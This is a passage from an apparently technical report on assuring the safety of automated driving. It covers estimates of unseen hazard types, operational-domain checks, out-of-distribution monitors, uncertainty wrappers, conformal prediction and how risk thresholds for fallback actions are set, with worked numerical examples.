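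For driving, engineers can estimate the rate of new types of unusual condition by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the hours driven. Suppose a fleet drives for 100,000 hours and meets 20 types exactly once each. The expected rate of new types is then 20 ÷ 100,000 = 2×10⁻⁴ per hour, or one every 5,000 hours. If 1% of these encounters led to severe or worse injury, they would cause 2×10⁻⁶ such injuries per hour. That is about 13 times the rate of 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour for human drivers in the BMW example. A safety factor of 2 sets the limit for the automated car at half the human rate, so the injury rate would be about 27 times the limit.

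The estimate also helps a manufacturer set its reserve for overlooked hazards. If the reserve is one fifth of the automated car's limit, it is 1.5×10⁻⁸ severe or worse injuries per hour. If each new type has a 1% chance of causing such an injury, new types can appear only about once in 670,000 hours without exceeding the reserve. The fleet in the example meets them more than 130 times as often as that, so its manufacturer would have to make the car much better at handling surprises or restrict its ODD to roads with fewer of them.

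The 1% chance of severe injury is hard to establish. If none of the 20 one-time encounters caused a severe injury, and each had the same independent chance of doing so, the 95% upper bound on that chance is still 14%. Simulating variations of the 20 encounters could narrow the estimate, but the next new type of encounter may be more dangerous than any of them.

Chance also affects the count of 20. If another eight types had appeared exactly twice, the standard error of the estimated rate would be about 30%. Even a count of zero would not rule out undiscovered types, because a type that occurs once in 33,000 hours has a 5% chance of not appearing in a 100,000-hour log. If each occurrence had a 1% chance of causing severe injury, that type alone would add 3×10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, twice the human rate for all causes.

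If there are many rare types of triggering event, more driving reduces the risk from new types only slowly. Imagine 1,000 types that each occur once in a million hours. After 100,000 hours, the fleet still meets new types at a rate of about 9×10⁻⁴ per hour. After a million hours, the rate is about 3.7×10⁻⁴ per hour, only 60% lower after ten times as much driving. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that, with such a long tail of rare triggering events, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any developer can afford.

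The formula estimates the combined rate of all unseen types, but it does not help engineers guess what the next new type will be or design for it.

### What counts as a new type

The result depends heavily on how engineers define a type. Suppose 12 of the 20 one-time types are pieces of debris, such as a mattress, a ladder and an exhaust pipe. If the engineers merge them into one "debris" type, that type has appeared 12 times and only eight one-time types remain. The estimate then falls from 2×10⁻⁴ to 8×10⁻⁵ per hour, even though the roads are just as dangerous. If the engineers instead distinguish every combination of object, position and lighting, every encounter counts as a new type.

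A reasonable rule is to merge two types only if the car handles them in much the same way. If the lidar detects a mattress reliably but a flat ladder only at short range, the two objects belong to different types. The probability of harm must then be estimated for the same types as the rate. As with the risk budget, engineers should fix the definitions before they see the results.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates what share of use falls into states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. It divides the same wearable motion-sensor data first into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and finally into 78 combinations that also include how vigorously the person moved. The poorly covered share grew with each finer division.

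Pal and colleagues' best-known figure is that about 95% of use fell into states with fewer than five examples when they divided the motion data still more finely. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and present the match as evidence of a general pattern, but they could have obtained a different percentage by dividing either data set differently. They also calculated these figures from the observed shares, which give unseen states a probability of zero, rather than from the Good–Turing formula.

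Here too, engineers have to count encounters instead of images. A camera that films a mattress for ten seconds records hundreds of images of it. If engineers count each image, the mattress is no longer a type seen only once, and the estimate comes out far too low.

Somebody also has to notice the new types. A car that mistakes a mattress for road surface will not record an unusual object. If engineers review only the recordings that the car flags, their count of surprises will leave out the ones it did not recognise, which are more dangerous. Reviewing a random sample of ordinary driving would reveal some of them.

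Finally, the formula assumes that the next hour comes from the same mixture of roads, seasons and traffic as the log. A log from Bavaria in summer is poor evidence about a Norwegian winter, and no log can cover a kind of vehicle that nobody has built yet. Engineers can test the assumption by predicting how many new types they will find. If the log so far gives a rate of 3×10⁻⁴ per hour, they should expect about three in the next 10,000 hours. Finding ten would be very unlikely by chance, and would suggest that the roads or the way the fleet uses them had changed.

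### Checking the declared limits of the ODD

Leaving the operational design domain (ODD) is easier to deal with, because engineers know its limits and can build checks for them. A map and satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a motorway, a rain sensor can detect a shower, and the car's instruments measure its speed. Werling and colleagues also require closed doors and fastened seat belts in their example. If the driver does not take over when prompted, the car makes a controlled stop in its lane.

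The rate of harm from undetected exits is the exit rate multiplied by the share of exits that the checks miss and the probability of harm after a miss. Suppose rain starts during a traffic jam once in 200 hours of operation, the rain sensor misses one shower in 1,000, and one missed shower in 10,000 leads to a severe injury. The rate of severe injury is then 5×10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a small part of the budget. These numbers are invented, but engineers could measure the first two, since it rains often and they can test the sensor in thousands of showers.

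Other limits are harder to check. A car that must hand control to the driver before construction sites needs an up-to-date map or has to recognise the site with its cameras, but temporary signs and barriers vary widely. The driver also takes some time to respond, so the car has to drive safely for a short while after conditions cross the limit. Birkemeyer and colleagues therefore call for tests on both sides of the limit.

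Drivers can also switch a system on outside its operational design domain. ISO counts this as misuse, even in a car with a location check that should prevent it. One of the standard's examples is a driver who uses a motorway function in town, where the car does not react to a stop sign.

A limit that is too strict causes needless handovers. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise driving models could tolerate in six scenarios, and found that a single limit was stricter than necessary in four of them. It proposes a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on the share of severe errors, because two kinds of disturbance with the same average error can differ in how often they cause severe errors. Separate limits would keep the system available for longer, but the car would have to identify which scenario it is in, and could apply the wrong limit if it misidentified the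 scenario.

### Comparing live data with training data

Some monitors use statistics to detect inputs that differ from the training data, because no sensor measures this difference directly. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes one such monitor, SafeML, which the institute helped to develop. Before release, engineers record how certain features of the training data are distributed. In operation, the monitor collects a batch of new inputs and calculates how far their distribution is from the recorded one. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can ignore the network's output or switch to a fallback.

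One common distance, named after Kolmogorov and Smirnov, uses cumulative distributions. For each value x of a feature, F(x) is the share of the data at or below x. The distance is the widest gap between the two curves:

D = maximum over x of |F_live(x) − F_training(x)|

Another, the Wasserstein distance, measures the area between the curves for a single feature, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

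Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) converts the distance into an uncertainty score. The researchers spoiled images of German traffic signs with effects such as blur and fog, then fitted a curve that relates the distance to the network's error rate. They compared ten batches of ordinary traffic signs with ten batches of house numbers, and repeated the test for a person detector with everyday photographs and street scenes:

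| Task | Scores for familiar data | Scores for unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, compared with house numbers | 0 to 0.11 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| People in everyday photographs, compared with street scenes | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.43 to 0.47 |

The scores separate the data sets completely, but these are easy cases. House numbers do not look much like traffic signs, and the street scenes come from a different collection of images, so the camera, the framing and anything else may differ. A car needs to detect smaller changes in the images from one camera. Fraunhofer IESE also does not report how many people the detector missed in the street scenes, so we cannot tell from the test whether a score of 0.45 predicts the detector's errors there.

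Testing images in batches is better for detecting lasting changes, such as fog or a slowly ageing lens, than brief ones, such as a mattress in the road. In a batch of 50 images, one strange image can change the cumulative curve by at most 0.02. Ordinary variation between random batches of that size exceeds 0.19 about 5% of the time, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot detect the strange image. Using 50 consecutive images does not solve this, because they span less than two seconds at 30 images per second and are so alike that even a familiar street may look unlike the varied training data.

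SafeML also relies on the training data being representative. If that data contains many foggy images on which the network performs badly, the monitor will not raise an alarm in new fog, because the new images resemble the training data. A change in colour may trigger an alarm even though the network remains accurate. Since the monitor measures similarity to the training data rather than accuracy, engineers still need to measure errors in the new conditions.

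### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

To detect that the mattress is unfamiliar, the car has to assess each image or object individually. Pal and colleagues describe several common ways to do this. The simplest treats low confidence in the network's preferred answer as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Another computes an "energy" score from the network's raw outputs for all the answers, before the network converts them into probabilities. A third measures how far the network's internal description of the input is from those of the training examples in each class. In every case, engineers choose a threshold beyond which the car treats the input as unfamiliar.

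The detector adds two terms to the risk budget:

risk = rate of unfamiliar conditions × share missed × probability of harm after a miss + rate of false alarms × probability of harm per false alarm

The formula assumes that the fallback prevents harm whenever the detector works. If braking for a mattress can itself cause a crash, engineers need to add a term for harm that occurs even when the condition is detected.

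Take the earlier rate of 2×10⁻⁴ new types per hour and the 1% chance of severe injury. Suppose also that one false alarm in a million causes a severe injury, because the car brakes and someone runs into it. Three invented thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Share missed | False alarms per hour | Injuries per hour from misses | Injuries per hour from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
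| Lenient | 20% | 0.001 | 4×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁹ | 4.0×10⁻⁷ |
| Medium | 5% | 0.02 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 2×10⁻⁸ | 1.2×10⁻⁷ |
| Strict | 1% | 0.5 | 2×10⁻⁸ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 5.2×10⁻⁷ |

The medium threshold is the best of the three, but its total exceeds the automated car's entire limit of 7.5×10⁻⁸. The strict detector finds nearly every unfamiliar condition but causes the most injuries, because it makes the car brake unnecessarily every two hours. Even the medium threshold produces about 100 false alarms for every real detection. If the fallback is to ask the driver to take over, drivers may stop taking the requests seriously.

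The share missed should also count dangerous conditions more heavily. A detector that uses the same camera image as the perception network may fail on the same objects. A grey mattress on grey asphalt could look like an empty road to both, so the conditions the detector misses may be the ones most likely to end in a crash. The formula multiplies averages, so it would then underestimate the risk, as in the blocked-lane example. A monitor that uses radar could catch some of these conditions.

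### Why known surprises are weak evidence about unknown ones

Engineers can test a detector of unfamiliar inputs only on examples they already have. Pal and colleagues note that many benchmarks use specially collected sets of outliers. These are useful for stress tests but leave out valid, rare conditions that resemble the training data in most respects, which are a common problem in practice. A detector may easily tell a house number from a traffic sign but fail to flag a traffic sign half covered by snow as unfamiliar.

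The number of images is again a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Suppose a detector catches all 10,000 unfamiliar images in a test, but they show only ten kinds of object. As evidence about new kinds, the test amounts to about ten trials. Even if the ten kinds were a random sample of all the unfamiliar kinds the car will meet, the 95% upper bound on the share of kinds missed would be 26%. To stay within the reserve of 1.5×10⁻⁸ injuries per hour, the detector in the earlier example could miss at most 0.75% of new kinds, before counting any harm from false alarms. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 400 randomly drawn kinds with no misses.

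Engineers usually test a detector of unfamiliar inputs with examples they can imagine, buy or simulate, rather than a random sample. Blur and artificial fog are popular because software can add them to any image. If developers also set the detector's threshold with these effects, it may have learned to recognise them rather than unfamiliar input in general. A fairer test withholds whole kinds of unfamiliar input from the developers until the end, instead of a few images of each kind.

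The types that appear only once in the fleet's log would make a better test set, since they come from real traffic and are rare enough that the fleet could easily have missed them. The developers would have to avoid using them to train the detector or choose its threshold. If the detector flagged all 20, the 95% upper bound on the share missed would be 14%, assuming the 20 types resemble those still to come. Combined with the earlier rate and a 1% chance of injury, that bound gives up to 2.8×10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour from missed conditions, still almost four times the limit for the whole car.

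## Estimating uncertainty for each output and acting on it

A detector of unfamiliar inputs may flag a mattress on the motorway, but networks also make errors on familiar things that are hard to see, such as a pedestrian in drizzle at dusk. To deal with these errors, a car needs an estimate of how likely each output is to be wrong.

An average error rate is too coarse to guide how a system acts on each output. The detector in the earlier example misses 0.149% of pedestrians overall but 5% in fog. Using the average in all conditions would understate the error rate in fog by a factor of more than 30, while using 5% would make the car drive as cautiously in sunshine as in fog.

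### Confidence scores and calibration

The last step of most classification networks turns the raw outputs into scores that add up to 1, such as 0.99 for "pedestrian" and 0.01 for "shadow". These scores resemble estimates of uncertainty, but Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that the scores some models give are mostly not real probabilities. They come from the training data, so they tend to be overconfident.

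Calibration uses new data to correct the scores. Engineers group new cases by score and count how many outputs in each group are right. If only 93% of the outputs with a score near 0.99 are right, the car should treat 0.99 as 0.93.

Even a calibrated score can be badly wrong in a particular situation. Suppose 10,000 outputs have a score of 0.99 and 100 of them are wrong, as the score implies. If 9,800 of the outputs come from clear weather and contain 60 of the errors, the other 40 errors are among the remaining 200 outputs, which come from fog. The error rate in fog is then 20%, not 1%.

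An estimate can also be perfectly calibrated and useless, for example if it is always the average error rate. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which also rewards estimates that separate easy cases from hard ones:

Brier score = average of (estimated error probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, and a lower Brier score is better. If a component has an error rate e and the estimate for every output is e, the score is e × (1 − e), so a useful method has to score lower than that.

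One way to get better estimates is to train several networks, called an ensemble, from different random starting points and compare their answers. The software library *probly* (2026) includes a method called a credal wrapper, which takes the lowest and highest probability that any network in the ensemble gives to each answer. If five networks put the probability of a pedestrian between 0.55 and 0.90, the wide range is a sign that the estimate is uncertain. But networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, and then the range is narrow and wrong. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, add that ensembles take a lot of computing and generally offer no statistical guarantee.

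### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, proposed a wrapper that treats the network as a black box and estimates its uncertainty using other information about the situation, such as a rain sensor's reading. The wrapper covers three sources of error: the network's general limitations, poor input, and use outside the conditions the network was built for.

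The first part of the wrapper measures quality factors, such as rain, darkness, blur or the distance to a pedestrian. The second part is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. The first question might be whether it is raining and, if it is, the next might be whether the pedestrian is more than 15 metres away. A learning algorithm selects the questions that best separate cases with many errors from cases with few. Each path through the tree ends in a "leaf", a group of cases with similar error rates.

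Engineers then run new, representative cases through the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf. From the count they calculate an upper bound on the leaf's error rate, in the same way as for a test of the whole component. Suppose that 1,000 calibration cases reach a leaf and the network gets all of them right. At 99% confidence, the bound p satisfies:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01

This gives p ≈ 0.46%. Whenever the car's situation falls in that leaf, the wrapper reports 0.46% as the uncertainty of the network's output. With five errors in the 1,000 cases, it would report about 1.3%.

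The last part is a scope check, which estimates the probability that the car is outside the network's intended conditions. Satellite positioning might show, for example, that a network trained on German traffic signs is in another country. A cautious way to combine the two estimates is to assume that every output outside the scope is wrong:

total uncertainty = 1 − (1 − probability of being out of scope) × (1 − bound for the leaf)

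If the car has a 1% chance of being out of scope and its leaf has a bound of 0.46%, the total is about 1.5%.

*Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a poster by the wrapper's developers, Kläs and Jöckel, shows how the parts work together when a network reports a 50 km/h speed limit in three situations. At coordinates in New York, outside the intended area, the uncertainty may be anything up to 100%. In Mannheim it is below 0.2% in dry weather and below 1.7% in heavy rain, both at 99.99% confidence. Even with no errors, a bound of 0.2% at that confidence requires about 4,600 calibration cases in one leaf.

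The decision tree's main advantage is that people can read it. An engineer who finds that the tree rates heavy rain as safer than drizzle can look for a mistake in the data. But the estimates jump at the boundaries between leaves. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, which may move the case to a leaf with a very different bound. They tried five smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. All five reduced the jumps but were harder to interpret and slower to run.

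The bound also still applies to an average, though over a smaller group. If the quality factors don't include low sun, a leaf for dry daytime driving will mix images from sun-dazzled cameras with clear ones. If a tree has 100 leaves, each with a 99% bound, about one of those bounds may be too low.

For a pedestrian detector, engineers also have to decide what the uncertainty estimate covers. An estimate attached to each detected pedestrian doesn't cover pedestrians the detector missed, so the car needs an estimate of how reliable the output is when it shows an empty road.

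### What the traffic-sign tests found

A car usually sees the same sign or pedestrian in many images, so it can combine several outputs. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, using 1,307 series of real photographs, each taken on the approach to a German traffic sign. They added nine kinds of simulated defect, such as rain, haze and a dirty lens. The network misread 7.89% of the test images. Taking a majority vote over all its outputs so far for the same sign reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

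Estimating how uncertain the vote is is the harder task. Errors tend to occur together because dirt on the lens affects every image in the series. Multiplying the images' error probabilities assumes that the errors are independent, which gives three images with an 8% chance of error each only a 0.05% chance of all being wrong. Groß and colleagues compared this multiplication with simpler rules and with a wrapper designed for sequences. That wrapper also uses the number of earlier outputs that agree with the vote, the length of the series, the number of different answers the network has given, and how certain the agreeing outputs were.

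| Way of estimating uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images, no vote | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, multiply the uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, take the highest uncertainty | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, take the lowest uncertainty | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, sequence wrapper | 0.0356 | 0 |

Overconfidence here is the part of the Brier score that comes from estimates below the observed error rate. Multiplication has a respectable Brier score but is by far the most overconfident method, and overconfidence is the more dangerous fault in a car. Always reporting the average error rate of the vote would score 0.0526, and the sequence wrapper improves on that by about a third. The wrapper's lowest bound was 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, and applied to 65.9% of the cases.

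That confidence level is probably too high. The calibration data contained about 110,000 images, but Groß and colleagues made them from only 392 series by adding different defects to the same photographs. If the calculation treats every image as an independent trial, as the usual formula does, it overstates the evidence. With 392 independent trials and no errors, the 99.9% bound would be 1.7%. Because the added defects varied, the evidence is stronger than 392 independent trials would provide, but weaker than 110,000 would. The test also didn't include the scope check.

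Jöckel and colleagues have since applied the wrapper outside traffic, to small networks that classify blood cells, so that a doctor could see upper and lower limits on the share of each cell type. For lymphocytes, a group of white blood cells, the best version they report reduced the Brier score to 0.00279, from 0.00468 for an estimate that is always the average. The calibration data again looks larger than it is, because its 2.3 million measurements come from only 33 donors. All of the donors were healthy, and the networks may well handle cells from patients with a blood disorder less reliably.

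Standards bodies have moved more slowly. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* describes a 30-month German project contributing to a planned international specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. The specification entered the work programme in August 2024 and was still at that early stage in May 2026.

### Conformal prediction

A wrapper takes one answer and estimates how likely it is to be wrong. Conformal prediction works the other way round. Engineers choose the acceptable error probability α in advance, and the method returns a set of answers large enough to meet it. The common "split" version has four steps:

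1. Train the network on one part of the data and keep n other labelled cases for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, calculate a score of 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call its value q.
4. For a new input, return every answer in which the network's confidence is at least 1 − q.

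With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.01, q is the 990th score. If q is 0.93, the set contains every answer with a confidence of at least 0.07. A clear image might give only "pedestrian", while a blurred one might give both "pedestrian" and "shadow". A car programmed to be cautious would brake in both cases.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the first 990. The guarantee does not require the network's confidence scores to be calibrated, although poor scores make the sets larger.

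However, the 99% is an average over all conditions. If 1% of pedestrians appear in fog, the sets could include every pedestrian in clear weather, miss every one in fog, and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can calibrate separately for each situation, but they need at least 1/α − 1 cases in each, because with fewer, no position in the list is high enough. The 22 pedestrians in fog at dawn or dusk in the CUBICS test are too few for an α below 4.3%. The blocked lane's limit of 5×10⁻⁷ would require at least about 2 million cases.

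That is also how many error-free trials the Bayesian mean needed for the same limit. The numbers are similar because the conformal guarantee is also an average, in this case over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. One set of 999 cases may give 98.6% coverage and another 99.3%. The wrapper's bound adds a margin for an unlucky calibration set and applies to each leaf separately, so it is closer to what a regulator would want. But neither guarantee holds if conditions change in ways that the calibration data does not reflect. For example, consecutive video images from one foggy street are not exchangeable with a calibration set from all over the country.

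*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods directly. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of answers, a combination of both methods adapted best to the situation. The wrapper's developers made the comparison, but the result is plausible because each method did well at the task it was made for.

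### Adding hazard analysis to the estimate

The wrapper learns from data which conditions matter. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from the hazards instead. Its example is automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car drives itself to a free space. The car must not hit a pedestrian while moving, and its emergency brake depends on a neural network that detects obstacles.

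The method begins with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object. Engineers trace the events that could lead to it and the conditions behind each event. For example, rain, fog, poor light and high speed make detection harder, and a wet surface increases braking distance. They arrange these events in a fault tree and convert it into a Bayesian network, the diagram with arrows and probability tables described earlier. Experts estimate the initial probabilities, which engineers can revise with data from simulations.

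Other parts of the network represent how well the training data covers the relevant scenarios, how thoroughly the detector has been tested, and how uncertain the detector is about the current image. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance estimate this last uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the same image through the detector's neural network several times and switching off a random selection of its internal units each time. If the outputs vary a lot, the uncertainty is high.

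While driving, the car enters its observations, such as rain and a speed of 20 km/h, into the Bayesian network, which updates the other probabilities. Suppose the detector misses 1% of obstacles in dry weather and 5% in rain, and it rains 10% of the time. The probability of a miss is 1.4% before any observation. It rises to 5% once the car detects rain.

This approach can include a known danger for which there is little data, because experts can supply an estimate, but the result is then only as good as their estimates. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in a driving simulator with changing weather and showed that it produces a confidence value in real time. They did not measure whether that value predicts missed obstacles or whether using it prevents collisions.

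Some details of the method need work. It measures data coverage as the number of relevant scenarios divided by the total number of samples, so a dataset of only ten images would get a perfect score if all ten were relevant. The method can also learn the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) from simulations, but one learned rule appears to be reversed. At higher speeds in heavy rain, the rule places the car inside its ODD when the fog value is below about 2,600 and outside when it is higher. If that value is visibility in metres, as elsewhere in the paper, the rule allows the car to drive in thicker fog but not in thinner fog. Because the rule is readable, an engineer can reject it.

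The larger difficulty is interpreting the confidence value, because it combines the chance of missing an obstacle with doubts about the training data and the tests. A confidence of 0.95 therefore cannot be used directly in a risk budget, which requires a probability of hazardous behaviour.

### From an estimate to an action

Suppose low sun shines into the camera as the car in the traffic jam approaches a partly blocked lane at 60 km/h, and the estimated uncertainty rises from 0.5% to 5%. The car could disregard the camera and brake if either the radar or the lidar detects an obstacle, instead of waiting for two sensors to agree. This works immediately but makes needless braking more likely. The car could also slow to 30 km/h, which cuts its braking distance to about a quarter and gives the sensors more time. If the glare lasts, the car could ask the driver to take over and, if nobody responds,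 stop in its lane. A handover takes several seconds, which is too long to avoid an obstacle 20 metres ahead, because the car would reach it in 1.2 seconds at 60 km/h.

The car can trust an output partly, rather than completely or not at all. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) describes one method that ignores the perception network above a fixed uncertainty threshold and another that gradually gives it less weight as uncertainty rises. In the second method, the car treats all possibilities as equally likely once uncertainty passes 0.5.

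Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, worked out how much a car or truck could gain from such estimates. In their simulation, one vehicle follows another and has to keep a safe distance:

safe distance = follower's reaction and braking distance − leader's braking distance

The dangerous error is to underestimate the grip of the road under the leader, because the leader can then stop sooner than the follower expects. Without a learned estimate, the follower must always assume the greatest possible grip. A learned estimate lets it keep a shorter distance when the road is slippery for the leader.

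The simplest design assumes the worst case whenever the uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. A more flexible design uses the full range of possible values and adds just enough margin to keep the chance of a dangerous error below a threshold. Both designs can instead use a threshold that depends on the situation. Groß and colleagues accepted an error probability of 10⁻⁵ when a driver was supervising and 10⁻⁶ otherwise.

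| Method | Average safe distance, 0.1 s reaction time | Average safe distance, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One uncertainty estimate for all situations | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Current estimate, fixed threshold | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Current estimate, threshold depends on supervision | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin, fixed threshold | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
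| Safety margin, threshold depends on supervision | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best method saves 4.3 metres with either reaction time, which is 29% of the distance with the fast one and 13% with the slower one. About 2 metres of this saving comes from adjusting the margin instead of switching to the worst case.

These results assume that errors in the grip estimate are normally distributed with a known spread. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, the outcome depends on values almost five standard deviations from the average, where there is seldom any data. It would be difficult to avoid this assumption by using an uncertainty wrapper, because a single leaf would need 4.6 million error-free cases to support a bound of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. Today's estimates are thousands of times coarser than the thresholds in the simulation.

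When several measurements are uncertain, the acceptable error probability has to be divided among them, much as a risk budget is divided among scenarios. Groß and colleagues point out that fixed shares are wasteful. The car may fall back because one estimate is slightly over its share, even though another is well under. Combining the uncertainties first and checking only the final distance avoids this, but the calculation must then account for errors that occur together.

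Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the error rates to veto individual actions. They use labelled data to calculate a range for how often perception confuses one state of the world with another. A "shield" tracks every state compatible with the observations so far and blocks any action whose probability of staying safe might be too low. In four case studies, the shield made the system safer than existing methods did. Its guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, so a change in the weather could invalidate it.

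### Assessing the risk of the situation

The risk from a given level of uncertainty depends on where the system is operating, so a threshold on uncertainty alone can lead to the same action at very different levels of risk. Suppose a detector has a 2% chance of missing a pedestrian who is present. If the chance that someone is about to step into the lane is one in a million on a motorway and one in a hundred outside a school, the chance that someone is about to step out and the detector misses them is 2×10⁻⁸ on the motorway and 2×10⁻⁴ outside the school.

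Dynamic risk assessment estimates this other half of the calculation while the car is driving. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, describe a framework called SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment). It uses Bayesian networks to predict how a situation may develop, based on the road layout, light, weather, traffic rules and how road users affect each other. It then rates the risk of the car's planned action, so the car can adjust its speed or distance. A separate assessment tracks what the car can currently do, based for example on how well its sensors are working.

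Schneider and colleagues want to replace fixed worst-case assumptions partly because excessive caution does not necessarily improve safety. Human drivers regularly break the distance rules that some automated cars follow, so a car that strictly follows them may surprise other drivers. They also admit that the uncertainty estimates for learned components are often so high that a car acting on them would intervene too frequently.

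A dynamic assessment can also make the car less careful, which is only safe if the assessment is right. If the model misses a school behind a hedge, the car may accept more uncertainty than it should. Schneider and colleagues therefore keep a simple, conventionally engineered safety layer underneath, with final responsibility for safety. Groß and colleagues quote a related warning from ISO 26262 that engineers must not describe situations in such fine detail that the safety requirements become inappropriately lenient. Splitting any hazard into enough separate situations makes it look rare.

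### A controller that counts bad steps

In *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) tested a car that switches between two controllers for avoiding pedestrians. The normal controller assumes each pedestrian's measured position is correct and keeps close to the planned path. The conservative one considers many possible positions for each pedestrian and plans for the worst 5% of outcomes.

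A monitor determines when to switch. At each control step, it calculates whether the car is keeping a required safety margin, and marks the step "bad" if not. The car is allowed one bad step in any five. The "risk budget" in the title is this count, not an accepted rate of harm.

Chang and colleagues reason that good steps build up a reserve of safety, which an occasional bad step can use. They prove that after five steps, one of them bad, the car is still safe if it started safe and the bad step falls short by no more than 3.8 times the required margin. The proof assumes the worst order, with the bad step last.

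They then simulated 1,500 encounters with one, two or three pedestrians. The hardest 300 had three pedestrians, each up to 5 metres from the measured position in either direction. A run counted as successful if the car never came within 2.8 metres of anyone.

| Controller | Successful runs | Average closest distance | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only | 67% | 6.3 m | 22 ms |
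| Conservative only, strict | 98% | 11.3 m | 56 ms |
| Conservative only, some slack | 97% | 12.0 m | 75 ms |
| Switches if the budget is used up and no solution is found | 94% | 7.1 m | 24 ms |
| Switches whenever the budget is used up | 96% | 8.3 m | 26 ms |

Switching gives most of the safety of the conservative controllers with much less computation and smaller detours. In another comparison, the car used the conservative controller in about 1% to 3% of steps. With 300 runs, the difference between 96% and 98% is six runs, which could be due to chance.

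A failure rate of 4% to 6% is still high, even for a deliberately difficult test, and it shows how much depends on the proof's assumptions. The monitor switches controllers after too many bad steps but cannot guarantee that the next step will be good. Even in successful runs, the software reported finding no solution within the limits in about 16% of steps. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that switching may come too late once the car is in an unsafe position. They plan tests with real hardware and on the road.

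### Where to set the threshold

As with a detector of unfamiliar inputs, a lower threshold catches more errors but also causes more unnecessary fallbacks. If the fallback is certain to prevent the harm an error would cause, the car should use it when:

error probability × probability of harm after an error > probability of harm from the fallback

Suppose an error leads to a severe injury in one case out of 100, and a fallback such as sudden braking does so in one out of 20,000. The best threshold is then 0.00005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.5%. To see what happens on either side of it, imagine a wrapper with three leaves. The first contains 90% of encounters and has an error rate of 0.1%, the second contains 8% with a rate of 1%, and the third contains 2% with a rate of 10%. For 100,000 encounters, the results are:

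| Threshold | Fallbacks | Unnecessary fallbacks | Errors without a fallback | Severe injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 0 | 370 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 170 | 1.8 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 9,720 | 90 | 1.4 |
| 0.05% | 100,000 | 99,630 | 0 | 5.0 |

The lowest threshold causes more injuries than having no fallback. Even at the best threshold, 97% of the fallbacks are unnecessary, so a high share of false alarms does not by itself mean that the threshold is wrong.

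The best threshold changes with the traffic. If a truck is following closely and sudden braking is ten times as dangerous, the threshold rises to 5%, and the car should no longer brake for cases in the second leaf. Slowing down gently is less dangerous than braking hard, so its threshold should be lower. A sensible design would respond mildly at low uncertainty and use drastic responses only when they are clearly worth the risk.

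Engineers also have to decide which estimate to compare with the threshold. For the leaf with no errors in 1,000 cases, the Bayesian mean is 0.1% and the 99% upper bound is 0.46%. With a threshold of 0.3%, the car would fall back if it used the bound but not if it used the mean. The mean suits this decision better because fallbacks injure people too, so exaggerating the uncertainty can increase the total harm.

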